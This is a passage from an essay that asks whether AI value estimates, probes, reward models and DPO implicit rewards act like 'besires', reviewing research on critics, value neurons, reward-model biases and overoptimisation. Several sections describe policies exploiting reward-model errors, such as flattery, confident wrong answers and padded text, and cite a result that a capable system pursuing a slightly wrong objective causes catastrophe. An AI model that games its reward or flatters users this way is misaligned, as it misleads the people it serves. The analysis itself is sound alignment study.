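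The comparison with a fixed model may also understate how much better the new critic tracked return during training, when its lead in getting the direction right grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 points, partly because the ordinary critic got worse. Even a small lead can add up over hundreds of updates.

Wang and colleagues also report that, with the new critic, the sign of the advantage matched the sign calculated from measured success rates 15.3 to 19.9 percentage points more often. This sign determines whether training encourages or discourages a token. The result is weak evidence that the new critic tracks return better. The advantage in this test is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the estimate, so any estimate strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive sign after a success and a negative one after a failure. The new critic's estimates always stay in that range, but an ordinary critic's can fall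 outside it. Keeping an ordinary critic's estimates in range, with a matching loss function, also improved training, though by less.

Kazemnejad and colleagues provide the best evidence that tracking individual steps matters. They removed the critic and left the rest of PPO unchanged. At each step they had the model finish the solution nine times and used the average result as the value estimate. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70 to 90 percent of the time, whereas the critic's accuracy started low and reached 65 percent. Each round of training took longer, but the models matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. When training subtracts a critic's estimate from the outcome, the critic's errors cancel on average, but Li and colleagues point out that the errors may not cancel in any particular batch of solutions.

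### Predictions of success inside language models

A critic is a separate output that engineers train and usually discard. A better candidate for a besire would be a prediction that the language model itself makes, and still makes when people use it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, or *probe*, to predict from one layer's hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. They then removed the probe's least important inputs and found that it predicted success about as well from less than 1 percent of the numbers as from all of them. They call this small subset "value neurons".

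Before the model starts writing, the probe is only modestly accurate. Given one problem that the model will solve and one that it won't, the probe scores the first higher 67 percent of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone achieves 62 percent, and for one of the four models it does better than the probe. At this stage the probe may mostly be picking up how hard the question looks, much as ordinary critics do. By the end of the answer, the probe's accuracy on the same comparison is mostly above 80 percent.

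Xu and colleagues also looked for units that register changes in the chance of success, which they named "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells associated with TD errors. They measured these changes by having the model finish its solution several times from the end of each paragraph. In their examples, one unit's activity peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall relationship is weaker. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured changes averaged 0.28 across layers, even though they counted only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.

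To test whether the value neurons matter, the researchers set the top 1 percent of them to zero, one layer at a time. The model normally solved 75.2 percent of MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

| Units set to zero | Accuracy on MATH500, averaged over four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units that best predict the next token | 76.4% |

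The damage was smallest in layer 2, with a fall to 37.0 percent, and largest in layer 5, with a fall to 1.2 percent. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.0 to 52.8 percent. It had little effect on factual recall, where accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one test and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on another.

Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and say they aren't conclusive evidence of causation. A probe trained on different answers might select different units. The selected units may also overlap with units that have unusually large values, and deleting those could disrupt the model whatever they represent. Deleting several other sets of units known for their outsized values or effects did much less harm, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for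 an independent, preregistered replication but don't report its results.

### Why damage doesn't show steering

The units that a probe selects for predicting success could also carry other information that the model needs for reasoning. Disabling them could then hurt performance even if the model never uses the prediction. The fall to 1.2 percent looks more like general breakdown than a response to a lower estimate of success. A model with a lower estimate might check its work more often or try another method, and it would presumably still solve some easy problems.

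Reasoning may also have suffered more than factual recall simply because a mathematical solution can take hundreds of tokens, while a recalled fact takes only a few. If the damage gave each token a 0.3 percent chance of ruining the answer, a five-token answer would be unaffected 98.5 percent of the time and a 300-token solution only 41 percent. Reasoning would then suffer far more than recall even if the missing units had nothing to do with reward.

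A better experiment would raise and lower the prediction without damaging the model's other abilities. Researchers could give a model a half-finished solution and let it choose between continuing and starting again. If lowering these units' activity made the model start again more often, and raising it made the model continue, while its grammar and arithmetic stayed intact, that would be good evidence that the model acts on the prediction. They would also need to check that a probe in a later layer detected the altered prediction, and that equally large changes to other units had no such effect. Xu and colleagues suggest a version of this as a next step.

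They did use the dopamine neurons to influence what models write, but in a different way. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates, and the procedure kept the one the dopamine probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3 percent over three models, compared with 66.1 percent when the choice was random. The prediction affects the result here through a selection rule that the researchers added, as it does when a critic is used to guide a search. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the prediction without such a rule.

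### Signals that resemble TD errors

A language model can also learn from rewards described in its prompt, without changes to its weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it went left or right twice and then received a reward. The first choice earned nothing but determined which rewards were available for the second. The model played 100 runs of 30 rounds each, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each run. It often found the best route, and a Q-learning model described its choices better than a model that considered only immediate rewards.

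The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features, to look for signs of TD learning. One feature's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model. It jumped when a reward was unexpected or when a choice led somewhere new. Setting this feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner. Deleting the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's. Pushing the TD-like feature to a large negative value also weakened the signals in later layers that resembled action values and TD errors.

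This is stronger evidence of steering than a drop in mathematics scores, because the feature seems to be part of the computation that leads to the choice. But any damage that makes choices more random will also make them less like Q-learning. A better test would raise the feature right after Llama went left and check whether Llama went left more often the next time it faced the same choice. The correlation is also the highest the researchers found among many features and 80 layers, so it is probably somewhat higher than it should be.

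Other experiments in the same work suggest that these signals are not motives in themselves. In one, Llama predicted the moves of another agent, a Q-learner crossing a grid, and some of Llama's features tracked that agent's action values and TD errors. Deleting four of the TD-like features made Llama's predictions worse. Llama was representing what would be good for the other agent, and a chess player can work out what would be good for an opponent without wanting the opponent to win. In another experiment, Llama read a sequence of names generated by a random walk through a network and learned to predict the next one. Signals resembling TD errors appeared there too, although the task involved no reward.

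In the left-or-right game, the prompt told Llama to maximise its reward. Nobody yet knows whether the same features would still track reward if the prompt asked for the lowest total instead. If they did, and Llama's choices reversed, then the features would only provide information about reward, and the instruction would determine whether Llama sought or avoided it, as Humeans would expect.

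## Reward models: predicting human judgments

In most of the systems described so far, a simple rule supplied the reward, such as 10 for reaching the coin or 1 for a correct answer. Nobody can write such a rule to measure how helpful an explanation of a tax form is. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person chooses, and train a network to predict the choices by giving each answer a score. That score then serves as the reward. Christiano and colleagues trained agents this way in 2017, using people's choices between short video clips of the agents' behaviour. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to produce InstructGPT, which followed written instructions much better than GPT-3 did.

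A reward model predicts human approval, whereas a critic predicts a number that a program will produce. Reward models are therefore closer to the moral judgments that philosophers introduced besires to explain.

### Learning a score from choices

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers give it a new output that returns a single number, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score, r. To turn two scores into a prediction, most of them use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The *Bradley–Terry rule* makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the scores:

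$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 0.73. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chooses B.

After each comparison, training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the person didn't choose, which is 0.27 after the expected choice and 0.73 after the surprising one. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the changes cancel out, because 73 × 0.27 is about the same as 27 × 0.73, and the difference between the scores stays at 1. If only half choose A, the difference shrinks towards 0. So a reward model passes the tracking test as long as training continues.

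A single score is harder to interpret. If we add 100 to both scores in a comparison, say 2 and 1, the probability and the loss don't change. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores can even shift by a different amount for each prompt without affecting the comparisons. So if a tax explanation scores 2.1 and a poem scores 1.5, we can't tell from the scores which is the better piece of work. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had to supply the missing information separately, by teaching reward models each prompt's average rating.

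The difference between two scores for the same prompt tracks the log-odds that a person would pick one answer over the other. A 73 percent chance of picking A could mean that everyone wavers between A and B, or that 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. Raters are often divided in the second way. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which several people rated the same answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Their ratings were at least two points apart for 43 percent of the answers, and 24 percent of the answers received both low and high ratings. The paper's reward model outputs a spread of possible scores, which split into separate clusters more often where raters were polarised (63 percent of cases) than where they nearly agreed (38 percent).

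A single score also leaves out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60 people in 100 find A slightly better than B, and the other 40 find A much worse. A model trained on their choices will score A higher, even if B would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues, cited in *Diffusion Reward Models*, proved that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, Bradley–Terry training in effect ranks answers by Borda count (how often each would beat the alternatives) rather than by average benefit.

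### Four things a score might be about

When someone says that a reward model has learned "what people prefer", they might mean what the model's raters chose, what people in general would choose, what people would choose after careful reflection, or what is good. These often coincide. For example, a tax explanation that gives the wrong deadline is bad by all four standards if the raters notice the mistake.

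A hurried rater may choose the longer of two answers because it looks thorough, then regret the choice after reading both. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. An older model usually picked the padded correct answer over the incorrect one, but did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect answers were similar in length, so it had apparently learned to reward length and little else.

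Several newer models made the opposite error. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Presumably few raters would choose a wrong answer because it was shorter, so these scores don't match even what people would choose, and training on more comparisons between short wrong answers and long correct ones should correct the error.

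Flattery is harder to correct. Suppose a user shares a poem, and one answer praises it while the other points out its clichés. If raters enjoy the praise, collecting more of their choices will only strengthen the bias, and a larger and more varied group may enjoy it too. To learn what people would choose on reflection, developers would need judgments made under different conditions, perhaps a month later, after magazines have rejected the poem. Fein and colleagues found that current reward models still favour agreement with the user. Removing one direction from the network's internal activity reduced the biases about length and uncertainty, but it didn't work well for flattery.

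Reflection may not help raters catch confident errors either. All five models gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer was the hesitant one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. A rater who doesn't know the answer could think for an hour and still reasonably prefer the confident reply. Only someone who knows the answer or can look it up can supply evidence against that reply.

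The training data can therefore directly correct a score only as a prediction of what these raters chose. If the raters are a fair sample, the data are also evidence about what people in general would choose. They are evidence about what people would choose on reflection, or about which answer is good, only as far as the raters' choices are a guide to those things. A pollster can predict which of two dishes a village will praise without wanting to eat either. If a reward model only predicts people's choices in this way, its score is an ordinary belief about people. A score that tracked whether an answer was good would be much more like the moral judgments that philosophers had in mind when they discussed besires.

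### How accurate the scores are

Reward-model benchmarks also differ in which of these facts they test. Most questions in *RewardBench 2* have a correct answer. The reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, which may be the one that is factually accurate, stays on topic, or follows an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. Of the more than 100 models its developers tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score, 84.1 percent. It scored 98.4 percent on staying on topic but only 66.3 percent on following precise instructions. Fein and colleagues reported in March 2026 that it still ranked first.

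*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether a reward model detects small errors and resists superficial polish. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores in which two earlier Skywork models were right on 42 and 49 percent of the hardest comparisons, no better than chance. One version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was right on 93.5 percent.

Reward models do less well when they have to predict people's choices. On the human-preference part of a benchmark called PPE, the best model in the comparison by Wang, He and colleagues reached 70.6 percent accuracy. Much of the shortfall may be unavoidable because people disagree. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, even the best possible prediction will be wrong about the other 27. In one widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters agreed with one another only about 63 percent of the time.

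*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which models ranked about seven answers to the same request by how well they met a list averaging five constraints. People had checked each answer against the constraints one by one. The researchers measured how closely each model's ranking matched the human one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

| Test | What the reward model must match | Guessing | Highest result |
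|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | The one good answer in four | 25% | 84.1% |
| RM-Bench, hardest comparisons | The answer with better content, despite style | 50% | 93.5% |
| PPE, human preferences | A person's choice between two answers | 50% | 70.6% |
| *IF-RewardBench* | A ranking based on people's checks | 0 | 0.609 (people: 0.755) |

The score of 0.609 came from Gemini 3 Pro, a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge. Every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can rank several fairly good answers, which it has to do in training.

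A reward model's scores depend partly on the pretrained model it was built from, as well as on human judgments. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher than those built on Llama did, and ranked words about individual achievement lower.

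The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any training on preferences. They trained their own reward models from both starting points, and the difference shrank early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. It was still striking in another group's models after more than 630,000, though that group had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

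A reward model's score can be like a belief even if it reflects an inherited bias, since people also start with assumptions that evidence changes only slowly. But the comparisons used in training rarely concern the greatest thing ever, and an assumption can survive any amount of evidence that doesn't bear on it. Two developers who collected the same judgments could therefore give their chatbots different values without noticing, if their reward models inherited different biases.

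### Reward models that reason in words

*Think Twice* (2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which return a number immediately, from generative ones, which write a critique first, and reasoning ones, which work through the problem before judging. In the procedure that *Libra* (2025) describes, the model receives the question, one or more candidate answers and the criteria, writes a judgment in ordinary language, and then gives a rating or a ranking. The model can give a mathematical answer a low score because it redid the calculation and got a different result.

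This seems to help most when the judge has to work something out. On *RewardBench 2*, Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge scored 89.8 percent in mathematics, against 77.6 percent for the Skywork model that led overall. It did worse at recognising answers that stayed on topic. A judgment that depends on inference is also more like a human belief than a score from a single pass through a network is, because a new fact in the prompt can change the reasoning and therefore the score.

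Judges that reason can still make the same mistakes as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models from different companies were more accurate than smaller open models on the original RewardBench, but tended to be wrong about the same cases. The votes of six leading models provided about as much evidence as 1.88 independent judges. Adding five smaller models raised the figure to 3.83.

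*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared AI judges with people using a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect. Agreement among the five best judges was 0.46, but their agreement with humans was only 0.28. They also called ties much less often than people did. Only one judge was more accurate than a rule that always gave the most common label. When developers check one model's scores against another's, any agreement they find may therefore reflect a habit the models share.

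### How the score changes what a system does

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>. They measure the distance with the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. Training tries to maximise

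$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where β sets the size of the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues give the policy that would achieve the maximum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, which score 2 and 1. If β is 1, the ideal trained model writes the first answer 73 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, it writes the first answer about 22,000 times as often as the second. Adding 100 to both scores would again make no difference, but multiplying both by 10 would have the same effect as dividing β by 10. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different chatbots.

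During this training the score passes the steering test. If an engineer reversed its sign, the language model would learn to write the answers that people reject. Its influence is more basic than that of the critic trained alongside it, which only predicts the reward model's score, and whose errors can cancel out on average. But developers usually leave the reward model behind after training, as they do the critic, and deleting it or reversing its sign would then have no effect on what the chatbot writes. (Some training methods do without a separate reward model and use an implicit reward, which comes from the language model's own probabilities.)

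In best-of-n selection, the reward model is part of the acting system. In the earlier example, the user received the draft about the tax form that scored 2.1. If an engineer had lowered that score to 1.0, the user would have received the draft that scored 1.2 instead. The score therefore passes the steering test as directly as a Q-learner's action values do, and again only the order of the scores determines which draft the user receives.

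A reward model's accuracy also matters differently for choosing among drafts than for training. *RewardBench 2* compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with the quality of the answers they selected from 16 drafts, and found a correlation of 0.87. When the researchers used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, benchmark scores were much less closely related to the results. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results, and some with high scores did badly, mainly because they had started from a different language model than the one being trained.

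*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a more accurate reward model can be slower than training with a less accurate one if the more accurate model's scores for the starting model's answers are too close together. A reward model that gives every good answer 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 always ranks good answers above bad ones, but the model being trained hardly learns anything from such small differences. Best-of-n selection would work perfectly with the same scores.

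Some of a reward model's errors can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can get stuck for a long time on mediocre answers that receive fairly good scores. A reward model that scores such answers too low can steer the policy past them. How useful a reward model is for training therefore depends on more than its accuracy.

### What happens under pressure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as answers are optimised more and more strongly for a reward model's score. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the *gold* reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called *proxies*, to predict those labels. They then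 optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold reward changed.

At first both rose. Beyond some point, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold reward fell, which the researchers call *overoptimisation*. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning:

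$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold reward improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors eventually reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the penalty above.) For best-of-n selection, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, then falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and 0 at d = 4.

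We can convert these distances into numbers of drafts, because the KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 4 drafts gives a divergence of about 0.64, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives about 5.9. In the illustration, the peak at d = 2 corresponds to a divergence of 4, or about 148 drafts. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

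Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to better gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did hardly better than chance. In these experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward available at a given distance from the initial policy, and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A network with perfectly consistent judgments stood in for the human raters, so the curves show only what happens when a proxy fails to match a consistent judge. They do not include the further error that arises when what human raters choose differs from what is good.

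Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. They prove that no method can do much better, and that a suitable method comes close. In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

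If K is small, the system hasn't moved far enough to benefit fully from the data. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer who had used 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The theory assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, which makes each comparison less informative than it would be if it also helped predict the quality of similar answers.

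Reward models that reason before judging can do better on a fixed test and still be worse for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of five sizes to compare short stories. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned first agreed with a larger reference model more often than judges that answered at once. The researchers then used both kinds to train language models to write stories. In seven of eight matched settings, the language model trained with the judge that answered at once was better at its peak, according to the reference model.

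In one setting, the reference model gave the writers chess-style ratings. The writer trained by a judge that answered at once peaked at 961, while the one trained by a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the lower ratings. The reference model was also a learned judge, which agreed with readers' votes on 79 percent of the original pairs, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment still shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to what happens once a system starts writing answers to score well with that judge.

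### Why low error isn't enough

A reward model can have a tiny average error and still lead the trained model to give a bad answer almost every time. Suppose the reward model correctly gives a score of 0 to every answer except one bad one, which should get −5 but gets 20. If the starting model writes that answer once in a million times, the average squared error over its answers is 25² divided by a million, or about 0.0006, and the reward model would do very well on almost any test. But with β at 1, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the bad answer's probability, relative to the other answers, by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the trained model would write it 99.8 percent of the time.

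In practice, training might never find an answer this rare. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that errors about answers the starting model is very unlikely to write have a negligible effect on the usual training method. The calculation shows what the score favours, but how far the system moves towards it depends on how thoroughly it searches. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the extreme case of a highly capable system that pursues a fixed and slightly wrong objective about outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions this leads to catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would have been safe. They also argue that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount would give valuable results.

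Developers often try to remove the biases they find, but Lamparth and colleagues show how hard it is to tell whether they have succeeded. They trained a small language model using a leading reward model's scores, minus a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its results on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. When they trained it without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed. With the penalty, training apparently made answers sound more certain instead of making them longer.

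The researchers also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting it. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every test answer. The difference appears only in the answers that the newly trained system writes, so testers have to check those answers for several possible biases at once. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with evidence from such a check.

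### Why acting on a prediction makes it less accurate

Two things go wrong when a system selects answers by their predicted score. One is simple bad luck in choosing the winner. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus random noise, where both are normally distributed, independent and average 0. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with score s then has an expected quality of

$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

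If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 3 has an average quality of only 1.5. The scores are unbiased over all answers, but the highest ones are too high because choosing high scores selects for errors that raise the score as well as for good answers. Someone who buys the house she has valued most highly is likely to overpay for the same reason. But here a higher score still means a better answer on average, so random errors alone can't explain why the gold reward eventually fell.

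The other problem is that training moves the system's answers away from the ones people judged. Raters may have compared thousands of ordinary explanations of tax forms, but never one that repeats "this is absolutely correct" in every paragraph. If the reward model gives such an answer a high score, training will produce more of them, and more of the answers it scores will be unlike any it learned from. Raters would soon object if asked, but the reward model's weights usually stay fixed while the system is trained, so their objections wouldn't change its scores.

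This makes it harder to call a reward model a besire, though it doesn't rule it out. A state that both tracks and steers changes which situations arise, and it stays accurate only if evidence keeps coming in from the new ones. AlphaZero's value estimate gets such evidence, because the program plays out the games that its estimates lead to and training then corrects v. In the hallway with two doors, a Q-learner that overestimated a door would go through it and then lower its estimate, so only underestimates could last. With a fixed reward model, overestimates do the damage, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the model overrates and nothing corrects the model. Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new judgments as the policy changes, but this takes more human labour.

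The failure also shows that the score is closer to a belief than to a desire. Nora's desire for tea doesn't become less accurate, however many cups she drinks. Gao and colleagues could speak of *over*optimisation only because the proxy's score was supposed to match something else and could fail to. If the score were simply what the system wanted, an answer with the highest possible score would be a complete success.

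## Language models that serve as their own reward model

When a chatbot is trained with a separate reward model, developers can delete the reward model and keep the chatbot, so different states clearly predict approval and produce answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a training method that uses one network for both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues presented it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to train a language model on people's choices, and pointed out that the trained network is also an *implicit* reward model. If any AI system passes the unity test easily, it should be one trained with DPO.

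### Reading a reward off a language model

DPO starts from the ideal policy for training that rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the starting model, or *reference model*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here β is again the size of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers y to the prompt x add up to 1. Computing Z(x) is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But we can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

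$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for any two answers to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

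This formula predicts a person's choice using only the probabilities that two language models assign to the answers. The implicit reward is β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). DPO adjusts the language model π until the predictions fit the choices people made, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer, A, and halved that of the other, B. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069 for A and −0.069 for B. The margin between them is 0.139, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 53.5 percent of the time. If people choose A 73 percent of the time, the margin should be 1, and training would have to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 22,000.

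Training on each comparison raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and raises it more when the implicit reward was higher for the rejected answer. The same update corrects the model's prediction of which answer people prefer and changes what the model writes.

### Logits as action values

The derivation above treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the same idea to single tokens. Before each token, a language model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. In a version of reinforcement learning that gives a bonus for staying unpredictable, the ideal policy has the same form:

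$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{\,Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Q* is the *soft* action value, the total expected future reward after token a, including the bonus. If only two tokens are possible, their logits are 2 and 1, and β is 1, then V* is 2.31 and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. We can therefore read the logits as action values and a token's implicit reward as its advantage.

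To test whether these token rewards are meaningful, the researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit rewards changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere, although training had compared only whole summaries. This example is more an illustration than a test, but a second result also supports the idea. When the model searched for the most probable summary by keeping five partial versions at each step, its win rate against human-preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 percent. When it kept more versions, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. Ordinary reward models show the same pattern when a system optimises too hard for their scores.

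However, the mathematics shows only that *any* language model is optimal for some reward. Even a network with random weights, which writes gibberish, is optimal for a reward that favours that gibberish. Adding the same amount to every logit at some point in a text leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but gives different action values and a different reward. If someone added 5 to all of a Q-learner's estimates, the returns it later received would show that the estimates were wrong, but no similar evidence could show which of a language model's possible rewards is the real one.

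### One state, or one state described twice

A language model and its reward model can be seen as one thing because, while the reference model stays fixed, raising an answer's implicit reward is the same change as making the model more likely to write it. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) counts this as an advantage because the implicit reward always changes with the policy, while a separate reward model can become unreliable as the policy moves away from the answers people judged.

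The implicit reward also differs from a belief *about* rewards. A language model might learn from its training text that reward models tend to overrate flattery, and say so when asked. That belief would make it flatter people only if it also had some motive for scoring well. An implicit reward affects the model's answers without any such motive, because a higher implicit reward for a flattering answer is itself a higher chance of writing that answer.

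But the implicit reward can't diverge from the policy because we calculate it from the policy, which makes their unity suspect. In the same sense, someone who walks faster than she did last year has a positive "implicit reward" for speed, but nobody would conclude that she has a new state that both represents speed as good and moves her legs. The implicit reward also depends on the reference model, just as the walker's depends on her speed last year. A deployed chatbot usually doesn't contain its reference model, and comparing it with a different one would change its implicit rewards without changing anything it writes.

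The objection defeats the claim that every language model has a besire, but it is weaker against the claim that a model trained with DPO has one. DPO fits the model's implicit reward to people's choices, so evidence has shaped that reward, and it can be right or wrong about what people choose, whereas the random network's implicit reward was never fitted to any evidence.

Once training stops, people's further choices no longer change the implicit reward, just as new returns no longer change a deployed Q-learner's estimates. If people come to dislike a style they used to prefer, the model will keep favouring it until someone retrains it.

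Even unity fails on the strict reading, for the same reason it fails for a critic that guides a search. A separate rule selects tokens using the network's probabilities, and an engineer could make that rule favour improbable tokens without changing any implicit reward. The separate rule doesn't matter on the looser reading, because no other state in the system ranks the answers.

### How predictions and behaviour come apart

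An implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, but the model's behaviour depends on the resulting probability. Suppose the reference model writes A 1 percent of the time and B 8 percent. If training doubles A's probability and halves B's, as in the earlier example, they become 2 and 4 percent. The implicit reward is correctly higher for A, but the model still writes B twice as often.

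Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that, on most common datasets, the leading open models of the time gave the higher probability to people's preferred answer in fewer than 60 percent of comparisons. In the researchers' own training runs, DPO corrected fewer than 10 percent of the wrong rankings before overfitting began. Their analysis attributes this to how strongly the model favored the wrong answer before training. In the example, the model would write A more often than B only once its predicted preference for A passed 55 percent. If B had started out a million times as likely as A, the threshold would be 80 percent.

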